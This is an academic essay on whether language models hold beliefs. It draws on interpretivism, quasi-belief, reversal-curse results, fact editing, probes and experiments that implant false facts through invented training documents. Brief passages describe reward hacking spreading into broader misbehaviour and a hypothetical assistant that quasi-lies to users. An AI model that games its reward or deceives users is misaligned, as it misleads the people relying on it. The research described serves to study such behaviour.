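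Frankish attributes many beliefs to a language model but hardly any desires. Under Dennett's method, we should attribute the desires that a system ought to have given its needs. People want to inform and persuade each other because they are social animals who depend on cooperation. A language model does not have to keep itself alive or reproduce, and it gains nothing by informing anyone. Frankish therefore gives it a single basic desire, to play what he calls the chat game, just as a chess computer wants only to play chess. In the chat game, the player receives text and has to produce replies that would count as cooperative in a human conversation, meaning informative, truthful, relevant and clear. On Frankish's account, a language model only makes moves in this game and never advises or warns anybody.

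This is a plausible description of a system that does nothing but chat. Frankish says we should not describe people in the same way, because their talk is part of a much larger pattern of behaviour that includes many other actions systematically related to what they say. But some assistants now have a little of that larger pattern. Suppose the travel assistant notices that it has booked the museum for a Monday, and cancels the booking before it writes anything to the user. We could predict this from a desire to get the user into the museum, but hardly from a desire to produce suitable replies.

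Frankish also compares how people and language models use sentences. If I accept that I should avoid an additive and that a brand of crackers contains it, I will conclude that I should avoid the crackers, and I won't eat them. Frankish says that a language model shuffles such sentences without using the results for anything else. But an assistant does use the result if it writes out M and D (5 October 2026 is a Monday), infers C (the museum is closed that day) and then cancels a ticket. His conclusion about desires therefore depends on what a system can do besides talk.

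### Belief about the museum or about the reply

If a chatbot is only playing a game with sentences, perhaps its beliefs are about sentences. It might believe only that "The museum is closed on Mondays" is the fitting reply, not that the museum is closed on Mondays. Frankish considers this and suspects that the two descriptions would predict the same behaviour. If so, he regards them as two ways of saying the same thing.

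Whether Frankish is right depends on what makes a reply fitting. In his chat game, replies are supposed to be truthful, so a player must keep track of when the museum is closed to work out which reply fits. The belief about the reply then depends on a belief about the museum. Frankish explains the Balzac answer similarly, saying that ChatGPT thought the answer suitable because it believed that Balzac married in Berdychiv. But if a fitting reply is one that users will like, attributing a belief about the reply leads us to expect different things than attributing a belief about the museum does.

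| Situation | It believes that the museum is closed on Mondays | It believes only that users will like the reply "closed on Mondays" |
|---|---|---|
| A user clearly hopes to hear that Monday is fine | It may say so to please the user, but it will hesitate to book a Monday ticket | It says so, and we can predict nothing about the booking |
| A decorator asks which day would disturb the fewest visitors | It suggests Monday | It suggests Monday only if it also believes that the decorator will like that reply |
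| The museum's website announces a change to Tuesday, which most users have not heard about | It changes its answers and its plans | It goes on giving the answer that users expect |
| It schedules a delivery that needs staff at the front desk, and nobody will read its reasoning | It avoids Monday | We can predict nothing |

A defender of the second description could add beliefs about which bookings, deliveries and so on people would like. With enough additions, the second description would predict everything the first does, but at much greater length. By Dennett's test for real patterns, we should then prefer the belief about the museum. If the assistant behaves as in the right-hand column, it is misleading to say that it believes M, even on a generous theory.

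### Mallory's fictionalism

Someone who denies that machines have beliefs still has to explain why saying they do is so useful. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, suggests that we are playing a game of make-believe. He writes mainly about the meaning of what chatbots print. He thinks this text is literally meaningless because chatbots do not intend to communicate and follow no conventions.

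Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum thought the program had induced delusional thinking. Mallory doubts this, because if the secretary had believed the computer was a person, she should have been astonished to be among the first people to meet such a being, and perhaps worried about switching it off at night. He thinks she was more like someone in a theatre who cries when a character dies.

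We can also learn about the real world from make-believe. If I tell you that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you can find it on a map, although Italy is not a boot. Similarly, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is literally false on Mallory's view, because Siri says things only within the make-believe, but a listener can still learn from it when the film starts. We could treat belief reports in the same way. "The assistant believes that the museum is closed on Mondays" would be false, but a listener could learn from it what to expect from the assistant's answers and plans.

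A dispositionalist will reply that when we say a person believes something, we are also describing how that person is disposed to act. If belief consists in such dispositions, and a belief report about the assistant is useful because the assistant has them, then the report is true. The fictionalist needs a separate argument that belief requires something more, such as original content or consciousness.

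Mallory also argues that unless we are pretending, huge numbers of us must be deluded about chatbots. But someone who says that the assistant believes M could be neither pretending nor deluded, because some of what we say about chatbots could be literally true. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that our everyday practice gives us some reason to attribute states such as knowledge and belief to language models, provided that we understand those states in an undemanding way, though further evidence could override this reason. It recommends more caution about attributing consciousness.

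### Chalmers's quasi-beliefs

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers speaks only of quasi-beliefs, which avoids both pretence and a commitment to real belief. Interpretivists hold that a system believes that p if an appropriate method lets us interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes p. Chalmers uses the same condition only to define "quasi-belief". So it can be literally true that an assistant quasi-believes something, whichever theory of belief is correct. If interpretivism is right, every quasi-belief is a belief. Schwitzgebel's term "belief*" has a similar use for people whose doubts about machine belief concern consciousness.

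Chalmers also thinks that the quasi-believer is a virtual entity tied to the continuing thread of a conversation, not the network or any one computer. Different computers may produce successive replies in the same conversation, each receiving a record of the conversation so far. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* compares the virtual entity to an online shopping cart, which can persist even though no single machine holds it throughout. If the assistant says "Mondays" in one conversation and "Tuesdays" in another, on this account two quasi-believers disagree, and neither has contradicted itself. A company that says its assistant quasi-believes M is therefore generalising about many conversations, and one conversation is not enough to support the claim.

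One objection is that too many systems count as having quasi-beliefs. Chalmers accepts that a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the apartment has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover the floor. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, thinks this makes the idea much less useful. He says that even ELIZA could quasi-desire to know more about the person typing, yet it seems to differ from a language model in more than degree.

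A system can indeed easily have some quasi-belief or other, but particular quasi-beliefs can be harder to have. Nothing the vacuum cleaner does would lead us to interpret it as believing that the museum is closed on Mondays. ELIZA is a doubtful case even for quasi-desire, because it makes little use of what it is told and we can predict its questions from a few simple rules. Chalmers's definition requires an appropriate method of interpretation, and a method that ignored such facts would be a poor one. The objection does show that we learn little from hearing that a system has quasi-beliefs unless we also know which ones it has and how much of its behaviour they explain.

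The opposite objection is that language models are too unstable even for quasi-beliefs. Congdon points out that if he tells a model to play a villain, its quasi-beliefs seem to reverse at once. He would call this heavily context-dependent prediction rather than a psychological state. In reply to a similar worry, Chalmers says that interpretation needs only a consistent core. A model that contradicts itself too much on some point lacks that quasi-belief, but it can still have many others.

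This is a reasonable answer, and Congdon's villain may support it. A villain who wants to ruin a tourist's day would send them to the museum on a Monday. To do this reliably, the model has to use the information that the museum is closed on Mondays. Its statements about the museum and its quasi-desires have reversed, but its quasi-belief that M may have stayed the same. If the villain names a random day, however, we have no reason to attribute a quasi-belief about closing days. Chalmers's reply therefore does not guarantee the assistant any particular quasi-belief, and we still have to test for each one.

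### Lying and moral status

To lie is, roughly, to assert something one believes to be false, usually to deceive. We could define a quasi-lie by replacing the belief with a quasi-belief and the intention with a quasi-desire. An assistant would quasi-lie if it quasi-believed that the museum was closed, quasi-wanted the user to think it was open, and told the user that it was.

For many purposes, this description is enough. The user makes a wasted journey whether the assistant lied or quasi-lied, and the description helps us predict that the assistant will mislead other users when it has the same incentive. A company could use it to decide whether to withdraw the assistant. But it would not justify blaming the assistant the way we would blame a travel agent who lied. It also does not make quasi-lies easy to identify, because the difficulty that Smith and colleagues raised about the beliefs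 of a chatbot that contradicts itself applies equally to its quasi-beliefs.

Quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires give much less support to claims about moral status. On one theory of wellbeing, satisfying a being's desires makes its life go better. If quasi-desires counted, we would harm a robot vacuum cleaner by leaving a chair in its way. Almost everyone would reject that, so anyone arguing that an AI system can have a good or bad life must show that it has real desires, consciousness or something else that matters morally. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini therefore base their case on theories of what belief and desire are.

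Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, argues that cooperative speakers care about getting things right for each other, that this is a kind of respect, and that we owe respect to those who respect us. Because he thinks we do not owe language models this respect, he concludes that they are not cooperative partners in conversation.

An assistant that checks a museum's hours before it answers can at most be said to quasi-care whether the user has a wasted trip, unless we have some further reason to think that it really cares. Someone who thinks we might owe machines respect could reverse the argument and treat such checking as grounds for respect. But if quasi-caring were enough, a company could create a being to whom we owe respect just by training a chatbot to check its facts.

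## Whether language models draw the consequences of what they say

To decide whether an assistant believes, or even quasi-believes, that the museum is closed on Mondays (M), we have to find out what it does with that information. It might go wrong in three ways. It might miss a distant consequence, such as that the museum opens on at most 313 days in 2026, which requires counting the year's 52 Mondays and subtracting them from 365. It might miss an immediate consequence, such as that the museum is closed on 5 October 2026 (C), even when it has been given the information that this date is a Monday (D). Or it might affirm both M and its negation.

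People often miss distant consequences of what they believe, and Cherniak's minimal rationality allows for this. They also miss immediate ones when they don't have the premises in mind together, but missing C while thinking about both M and D would be strange. Affirming both M and its negation is the hardest of the three failures to reconcile with believing M, because no one could plan a Monday around both claims. But this is inconsistent only if the same believer affirmed both, and with a chatbot it is not obvious who the believer is.

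### Facts learned in one order

In the best-known failure, the model misses an immediate consequence. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on short sentences about invented people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The name always came before the description for thirty of these people, and after it for another thirty. Each fact appeared in thirty different wordings. They then asked the model questions in both orders.

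| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% correct | 0.0% correct |
| Description, then name | 96.7% correct | 0.1% correct |

When the training text had given a person's name before their description, and a question then gave only the description, the model assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one.

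This tests closure for a single premise. If Daphne Barrington is the director of the film, it follows that the film's director is Daphne Barrington. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that not every exchange of names is a valid inference. For example, if Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it follows that he is a child of hers, but not that he is her only child.

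Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real families. It correctly named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. When given the parents it had named and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time, even though it had ten attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer. This evidence is weaker, because the researchers did not know what text GPT-4 had been trained on, and its developers may have trained it not to reveal information about individuals. But older models without such training showed the same asymmetry.

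These models could make the inference when the prompt contained the original fact, but had trouble when they had to recall the fact from their weights. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training a network to produce B after A changes what it stores about A but need not change what it stores about B. A later controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), supports this explanation. It traces the failure to word order rather than a misunderstanding of inverse relations, and finds that the failure largely disappears when the training text includes both orders.

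Newer models do much better. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply the missing piece when shown the preceding passage. They then asked about the fact without the passage. Of the facts it had stored, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when the question reversed it. When GPT-5 could reason before answering, the gap shrank from 9 percentage points to 2. The comparison probably favours questions in the original order a little, because the storage test also uses that order.

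In multiple-choice tests, reversed questions were no harder than the others for any of the 13 models, and were easier for nine. So the models could usually recognise an answer they had failed to produce. Calderon and colleagues compare this to what psychologists call the feeling of knowing, when people who cannot recall an answer expect to recognise it. We don't say that such a person has no belief about who directed the film, particularly if they pick out the right name as soon as they see it.

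The original result is much less like ordinary forgetting. People find it harder to recite the alphabet backwards, but Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as theirs. If someone could tell you what Daphne Barrington directed, but was no more likely to choose her name than a stranger's when asked who directed the film, you would wonder whether they had learned a fact or only a phrase. The result is a good reason to doubt that GPT-3 believed what it had learned in that experiment, but it gives little reason to doubt that GPT-5 believes most of what it says about well-known people.

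Fodor's theory has particular trouble explaining this failure. If the network had an internal sentence meaning that Barrington directed the film, it should be able to use that sentence to answer both questions. Fodor could reply that the network has the sentence but can find it only by starting from her name, much as a reader can easily look up a word in a paper French-English dictionary only by starting from the French. The multiple-choice results fit this reply fairly well.

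Some training methods improve language models' answers to reversed questions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the training data and raised a small model's success on these questions from nearly zero to 50%. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, instead hid words in the training sentences, so that models had to fill gaps using the words on both sides. On facts about invented celebrities, two versions of this method gave 86.4% and 45.0% correct answers to reversed questions, compared with almost none after ordinary training. But in the networks' activations, a fact and its reverse were far apart, and the researchers found no common linear step from one to the other. The two therefore seemed to be separate entries, though a more complicated connection,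 which the researchers did not look for, may exist. If the entries are separate, the network has learned to answer both questions without inferring one answer from the other.

Dennett can accept two entries, since he cares whether attributing the belief predicts the answers. Attributing it to GPT-3 predicted them badly, because the model was right about people like Barrington only half the time when a question gave the name, and never when it gave the description. Saying that it could sometimes complete sentences beginning with her name predicted its answers better. A dispositionalist would say that GPT-3 matched only a small part of the profile for believing that Barrington directed the film, and that GPT-5 matches most of the profile for many facts, and more when it can reason first.

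### Edits to a single fact

If a belief has its own vehicle, changing the vehicle should change everything the system does with the belief. Researchers can attempt this by calculating a small change to a network's weights that is meant to replace one association with another. According to Berglund and colleagues, an early method of this kind, developed by Meng and colleagues, changed facts in only one direction, so that editing "A is B" did not also change "B is A".

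Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested a newer method, AlphaEdit, on Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. One of their 24 false facts was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is about 350°F). The researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which this was true, broke it into single sentences and used AlphaEdit to insert each one into the model. The edited models often adopted one aspect or consequence of the false fact and missed others, so their answers did not form a coherent view. The missed consequences included fairly direct ones, such as what safety rules a commercial bakery would need, as well as more distant ones.

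It is often unclear what else should change after an edit. Slocum and colleagues ask whether a model that comes to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law should also change its view of how long a year is, or suppose that something else keeps the year the same. In the museum example, if we edit the assistant so that it says "closed on Tuesdays", it should stop giving Monday closures as its reason for avoiding 5 October. But it can still say that the museum is closed that day without contradicting itself, because museums sometimes close for other reasons. An unchanged related answer may therefore be a missed revision without being an inconsistency.

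Hofweber and colleagues add that an edit differs from learning, because someone has altered the model's weights without giving it any evidence that the museum changed its hours. They still think that a model with beliefs ought to be consistent afterwards, however it acquired them. That seems right, but a clumsy edit tells us little about the beliefs the model had before. If a surgeon altered one of your memories and you then gave confused answers about it, we would attribute the confusion to the operation.

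The result matters most to representationalists. If AlphaEdit changes what the assistant says about opening hours but not its plans, then either the edit missed the part of the model that carries the belief or no single part carries it. The second possibility would count against claim (c), that the machine has a part carrying just this proposition. It would not count against interpretivism or dispositionalism, which do not require such a part. On those views, the edited model is a poor candidate for having the new belief because it shows so little of the behaviour that goes with it.

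### Facts implanted with invented documents

Training a model on documents that take a false fact for granted works much better. Slocum and colleagues had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as articles and textbook passages, for each false fact, and trained Llama on these together with the same number of ordinary web pages. They then checked whether the fact influenced the model's responses to tasks that did not mention it. For example, they might ask the model trained on the cake documents to write software for an oven, or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. The second task tests a distant consequence, since hotter ovens wear out sooner and cost more to replace.

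The implanted facts influenced all these tasks, though the most absurd facts did so less reliably. Simply stating the false fact in a prompt had a similar influence. The researchers then challenged the models in two ways. They told the models that they had just learned something false and should answer from common sense, and they had another model argue against the false fact over four turns of conversation. Models that had only read the fact in a prompt often abandoned it, while those trained on the documents mostly kept to it and even argued for it against the other model.

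This is the best evidence so far that a language model can hold something like a belief that guides distant inferences, but there are two reasons for caution. First, the invented documents came from descriptions that included some of the fact's implications, so the model may sometimes have repeated a consequence it had read instead of inferring it. Second, stubbornness is an ambiguous sign of belief. A person who keeps insisting on 450°F after hearing good arguments against it seems to believe it, but a good believer would sometimes change their mind. So a model that gives way to good evidence may have believed the claim beforehand.

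Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. They had it generate up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning, with instructions to check its knowledge for contradictions. In one case, its reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but it still chose 450°F. The model rarely reversed an answer once it had reached one. Together with GPT-5's results on reversed questions, this suggests that written reasoning helps a model more with retrieving stored information than with evaluating it critically.

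One of the implanted facts led to nearly contradictory behaviour. A model trained to accept the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but when researchers showed the model a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with it, the model correctly identified the law as false. A student who had learned a formula for an exam might do the same, and we could say that the student accepts the formula for solving problems but does not believe it. On Schwitzgebel's view, the model may be an in-between case, and it is more useful to say that it calculates with the law but rejects it when asked to criticise it.

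*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes another case in which what a model says about something poorly predicts how it develops. Models that learn to reward hack, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting a flaw in how it is marked, sometimes begin to behave badly in unrelated ways too. Jose and Stastny trained models on documents that described reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that the models could then learn it in later training without becoming worse in general. The models did speak favourably of reward hacking, but they became badly behaved anyway. Telling a model during the later training that reward hacking was acceptable did prevent the problem.

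The models may still have held the belief they expressed. People's beliefs do not logically determine how they will change, and someone who sincerely thinks that small lies are harmless may still become less honest by telling them. Jose and Stastny also found that the documents could steer later learning predictably when they added a new association without having to override an old one. Slocum and colleagues similarly had the most trouble with facts that contradicted basic knowledge.

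Training a separate model for each false fact is slow, so in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train a single model, Qwen3-8B, to accept any fact that appeared between special labels in its prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, placing the relevant fact between the labels for each document, and tested it on facts it had never seen. They counted a response as belief only if it relied on the fact without mentioning where the fact came from. On simple questions, the share of responses counted as belief rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000.

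Sutradhar and Roger's measure is stricter than the ordinary idea of belief in one way. If you say "According to the website, the museum is closed on Mondays", you probably believe that it is, even though you name your source. Before the training, Qwen often went along with the fact but nearly always said where it had come from, so the low starting figure doesn't mean that it ignored the fact. In another way, the measure may be too easy to satisfy. Sutradhar and Roger also rewarded some models for not mentioning the source, and they acknowledge that this could have taught the models to leave it out without changing what they believed.

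These models gave way more readily under challenge than models trained on a single fact. In one test, a user twice told the model that reliable sources said the opposite. Many people would reconsider after hearing that, so giving way is weak evidence that the model was only playing along. A better test for the museum example would compare how the model responds to an official notice that the hours have changed and to a user who merely repeats that they have. Someone who believes M should respond more to the notice.

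A defender of the intentional stance can treat the implanted facts that spread to code, budgets and arguments as good candidates for beliefs, since attributing one belief predicts many kinds of behaviour. A dispositionalist can say much the same and describe the exceptions separately. Representationalists will ask whether the documents gave the model a state that means that cakes bake at 450°F or taught it many separate habits. Such varied behaviour makes the first more likely, but they should also examine the model's internal states, because behaviour can mislead, as it did with Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' cues.

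### A claim and its negation

Someone who believes M but misses its consequence C has left a question open, which is a failure of closure. Affirming both M and its negation is, strictly, a failure of consistency, because it answers one question in two incompatible ways.

A chatbot may say yes to both claims because it tends to say yes to any question. To rule this out, one could ask an open question, such as "On which days is the museum closed?", or ask about a museum that does not exist. If the chatbot also says the imaginary museum is closed on Mondays, its "yes" about the real one is poor evidence that it believes M.

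Consistency also applies to degrees of belief. Language models assign probabilities to tokens, not to propositions, but Hofweber and colleagues propose a way to get from one to the other. Ask the model "Is it the case that p?" Add up the probabilities of all the replies that agree, such as "yes" and "indeed", and call the total as(p). Call the total for replies that disagree ds(p). The model's credence in p is then

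cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

This leaves out replies that neither agree nor disagree, such as "I can't check that". Suppose we ask the assistant about M, and the agreeing replies have a total probability of 0.56 and the disagreeing ones 0.14. Its credence in M is 0.56/0.70, or 0.8. If we then ask whether the museum is not closed on Mondays, and the agreeing and disagreeing replies each total 0.30, its credence in the negation is 0.5. The two credences add up to 1.3, but they should add up to 1.

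We can see what is wrong with this by measuring how far credences are from the truth, counting a true proposition as 1 and a false one as 0. The Brier score adds up the squares of these distances, so a lower score is better. We can then compare the assistant's credences of 0.8 and 0.5 with 0.65 and 0.35, which do add up to 1.

| | Score for 0.8 and 0.5 | Score for 0.65 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| M is true | 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.29 | 0.1225 + 0.1225 = 0.245 |
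| M is false | 0.64 + 0.25 = 0.89 | 0.4225 + 0.4225 = 0.845 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whether or not the museum is closed on Mondays. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the rules of probability, there are others that are closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model whose states aim at truth ought to follow those rules.

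The same rules connect M and D with C. If the assistant has a credence of 0.93 in M and 0.95 in D, its credence in C should be at least 0.88, no matter how its doubts about the two overlap. This test is fairer than asking whether the assistant believes C outright, because it allows for small doubts about the premises.

The formula works only for what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief, since a lying model's replies don't show what it believes. The credence it gives can also differ from the confidence a model expresses in words. If the assistant writes "I am certain that it's closed" when the formula gives 0.6, Hofweber and colleagues suggest that it may have broken a further norm of coherence. If an assistant writes that there is a 90% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, it has made two incompatible claims about the weather, whatever its credences are.

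People break these rules too. In a 1983 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a woman who had been concerned with social justice as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second cannot be more probable than the first, but 85% chose it. Some of them may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, but probably not all of them did. We still say that these students had beliefs about Linda. So the assistant's total of 1.3 is not enough to show that it has no belief about Mondays, particularly if its credence in M stays well above its credence in the negation.

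Few people, however, will calmly say that the museum is closed on Mondays and immediately add that it isn't, unless they are drawing a distinction. If a chatbot says both and goes on treating both as true after someone points out the conflict, we have little reason to attribute either belief to it. Dennett would find it particularly hard to attribute both, because doing so predicts nothing about a plan for Monday. A dispositionalist could at most call it an in-between case, because the dispositional profiles for believing M and for believing its negation conflict. Fodor can accommodate the contradiction most easily, since two contradictory sentences can sit in the same belief box until some process compares them. But he still needs each sentence to play the role of a belief, and it is hard for both to do so in planning the same day out.

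Language models learn from text that contradicts itself. Hofweber and colleagues point out that when a model gives inconsistent answers, we therefore cannot easily tell whether it has reasoned badly or learned its training data well. To address this, in related work led by Peter Hase in 2024, they trained a new model on partly artificial text in which they controlled the amount of contradiction. The model's probabilities tracked how incoherent the text was, which they take as mostly encouraging for the idea that rational norms influence models. But the model may simply have reproduced the mixture it was given. Settling on one answer when the text was divided would be a better sign of rationality. The model also fell far short of updating its credences as probability theory requires when the researchers gave it new information.

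### Which entity gave both answers

Suppose the assistant tells one user that the museum closes on Mondays and another that it closes on Tuesdays. If the underlying model is the believer, it has contradicted itself or has no settled view. If each conversation has its own believer, as on Chalmers's account, two believers disagree. A third candidate is the character the model plays, which can differ from the conversation because one conversation can contain several characters.

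Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue that such characters can have beliefs. Jonathan Birch thinks the lasting companion we seem to talk to is an illusion. Ten successive replies may come from computers in ten different data centres, and in his view only the written record connects them. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the exchange between the user and the model, and that its earlier states can affect its later ones through the conversation, whichever computer produces the next reply. For example, if a user scolds the assistant for being condescending, it may apologise more readily later.

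Keeling and Street rely on Dennett's test for real patterns. They compare a chatbot with a game of Dungeons & Dragons in which someone plays a ruthless queen. We can predict the game by attributing beliefs to the queen, but we do at least as well by attributing beliefs to the player, and we need the player anyway to explain what happens when she steps out of the role, so the queen is not an extra believer. Keeling and Street think that a chatbot has no such player behind it. They cite evidence that, outside conversations between a user and an assistant, the underlying model behaves much like one that has only had pre-training, and its outputs make little sense as the thoughts of any single agent. If so, the simplest psychological explanation attributes beliefs to the assistant character.

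This argument is reasonable for anyone who accepts Dennett's test, though Keeling and Street do not try to show that the test is correct. It is strongest for beliefs that belong to one conversation, such as a belief about what the user said earlier, and weaker for M. If the assistant says "Mondays" in a million conversations and plans accordingly in all of them, attributing M once to the model is much shorter than attributing it separately to a million characters. So for stable beliefs about the world, the standard that favours characters within a conversation seems to favour the model, or at least one character that recurs across conversations.

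The choice of believer changes what some results mean and leaves others as they were.

| What happens | If the model is the believer | If the conversation is | If the character is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conversations give different closing days | It contradicts itself or has no settled view | Two believers disagree | Two believers disagree |
| A user asks for a scene in which an honest guide and a mistaken one give different days | No contradiction, since it is writing a story | No contradiction, for the same reason | The characters disagree, if they are detailed enough to have beliefs at all |
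| A prompt designed to break the assistant's rules suddenly changes its personality and its answer | One believer now answers differently | One believer has changed its answer | A new character may have replaced the old one |
| The assistant gives both days in one conversation, and nothing else has changed | It contradicts itself | It contradicts itself | It contradicts itself |

The third row follows a suggestion by Keeling and Street, who distinguish sudden replacement from gradual drift. A character that changes slowly over a long conversation can remain the same believer, much as a child does while growing up.

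The reversal curse remains a problem even if each conversation is treated as a separate believer. Berglund and colleagues asked their questions in separate prompts, so the conversation that failed to name the director was not the one that had named the film. But both started with the same weights. Before anyone asked who directed the film, the conversation that failed was already disposed to answer correctly if asked what Barrington directed, so on most accounts it already had that standing belief, if any conversation did. Asking both questions in one conversation would not be a better test, since the first answer would supply the premise that the model had failed to recall.

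Similarly, a model with the same weights can use the inverse cube law in one conversation about gravity and call it false in another, depending on the task. Stalnaker's idea of a divided belief state describes this better than the idea of two separate believers, because it leads us to expect the same split whenever the task changes, even within one conversation.

Dividing the believer can explain an inconsistency if we can say in advance where the divisions fall. Suppose a company's instructions in one conversation state that the museum closes on Tuesdays. We can predict that the model will say "Tuesdays" and plan around Tuesdays in that conversation but not in others, so positing two believers with different information is a good explanation. But suppose we send exactly the same request twice and get "Mondays" once and "Tuesdays" once, because the program picks tokens partly by chance. Nothing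 distinguished the two conversations until the program picked that token, so saying that they contained two believers doesn't explain the difference. It would be more informative to say that the model answers "Mondays" about 70% of the time, if that is what repeated trials show, and that it has at best a moderate credence in M.

For a representationalist, what counts as the believer depends on where the vehicle is. If M is in the weights, every conversation shares it, and opposite answers in different conversations are a problem for the model. If the only vehicle is a sentence in one conversation's text, the belief is confined to that conversation. Dennett would choose whichever division predicts most with the fewest attributions. That may be the model for beliefs about closing days and the character for beliefs about what a user has just said. A dispositionalist can attribute M to anything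 with stable enough dispositions, but a single conversation may end before its dispositions become clear. We can estimate them only by running many conversations from the same starting point, and we then learn mostly about the model.

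## Whether a believed proposition can be found inside a language model

Running many conversations shows what a model is disposed to say, but is a slow and indirect way to find out whether it believes M (the museum is closed on Mondays). Researchers who have a model's weights can also record its activations while it processes a sentence, change any of them, and run the model again from the same starting point. Nobody can do this with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, think this access partly makes up for how little a language model does besides produce text. We can offer a person a bet to find out how confident they are, but a language model cannot collect its winnings and may not care about money.

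### How a probe works

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a network's activations as its input. To build one for truth, researchers usually proceed as follows.

1. They write many statements whose truth values they know, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly".
2. They feed each statement to the language model and record the activations at its last word in one chosen layer. This gives a list of perhaps several thousand numbers for each statement.
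3. They give the probe some of these lists, labelled "true" or "false". The probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Training adjusts the probe's weights until true statements mostly score above zero and false ones below. The language model's own weights stay the same.
4. They test the probe on new statements.

The probe never receives the statements, so if it does well at step 4, the activations must contain information about which statements are true. We can picture each list of numbers as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The probe's weights define a direction in this space. Researchers call it a truth direction if true statements lie further along it than false ones.

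A successful probe shows only that the language model contains the information. Hofweber and colleagues point out that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow knows nothing about it. The model might never use the information that the probe extracts. The probe's success also doesn't show that the state it detects is a belief. Keeling and Street (2024) note in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that a probe could succeed if the model had desires about these propositions and happened to desire the true ones more strongly.

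### Changing the board in Othello

Researchers test whether a network uses a piece of information by changing the relevant activations and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly. The best-known example comes from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board, and each move must trap some of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network only on lists of moves from Othello games. These lists show where each disc was placed but not its current colour, which a player needs to know to tell which moves are legal.

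Li and colleagues trained probes that could determine the state of each square from the network's activations, for example whether there was a black disc on e4. They then altered the activations so that the probe's output for e4 changed from black to white. According to Chalmers and to Millière and Buckner, the network then chose moves that suited a board with a white disc on e4. If the network had not been using this information, the change should have made no difference. If the researchers had merely damaged the network, we would expect bad moves, not moves that were legal on the altered board.

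This is good evidence that the network has a state that can be right or wrong about e4, as claim (b) requires. How to describe what the state represents is less clear. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, stress that the results depend heavily on which concepts researchers look for. Li and colleagues used relatively complex probes to recover the colours. Neel Nanda and colleagues later found that simple probes were enough if they classified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two descriptions. But someone who says that the network "believes that e4 is black" is using a distinction between black and white that the network does not seem to represent directly.

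Later work also cast doubt on whether the network has one unified model of the game. According to Millière and Buckner, the network seems to add up the results of many separate local rules, some of which conflict, to reach a prediction that is usually right. One rule might cover only how a particular move affects a few neighbouring squares. The finding from the intervention on e4 still holds, since local rules could produce a state that the network then uses. But the network may not handle unusual positions correctly just because it handles ordinary ones well. Millière and Buckner add that there is no evidence that the network plays out future moves on its internal board to find a good one.

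They also describe a way to use probes and interventions to explain a mistake. Suppose a language model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the model's state as plural, and changing that state to singular corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. We could do the same when the travel assistant includes the museum in a Monday plan. If its internal state indicates that the museum is open on Mondays, and correcting that state fixes the plan, the assistant was wrong about the museum. If the state already indicates that the museum is closed, the mistake came from how the assistant makes plans.

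### Probes that failed on "not"

Othello has fixed rules, and researchers can always work out what is on the board. Finding a general state for truth in a language model is much harder. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell reported truth probes that were very accurate on their test statements, none of which included negations. Levinstein and Herrmann tested similar probes on sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. This happened even when the researchers included some other negated sentences in the training.

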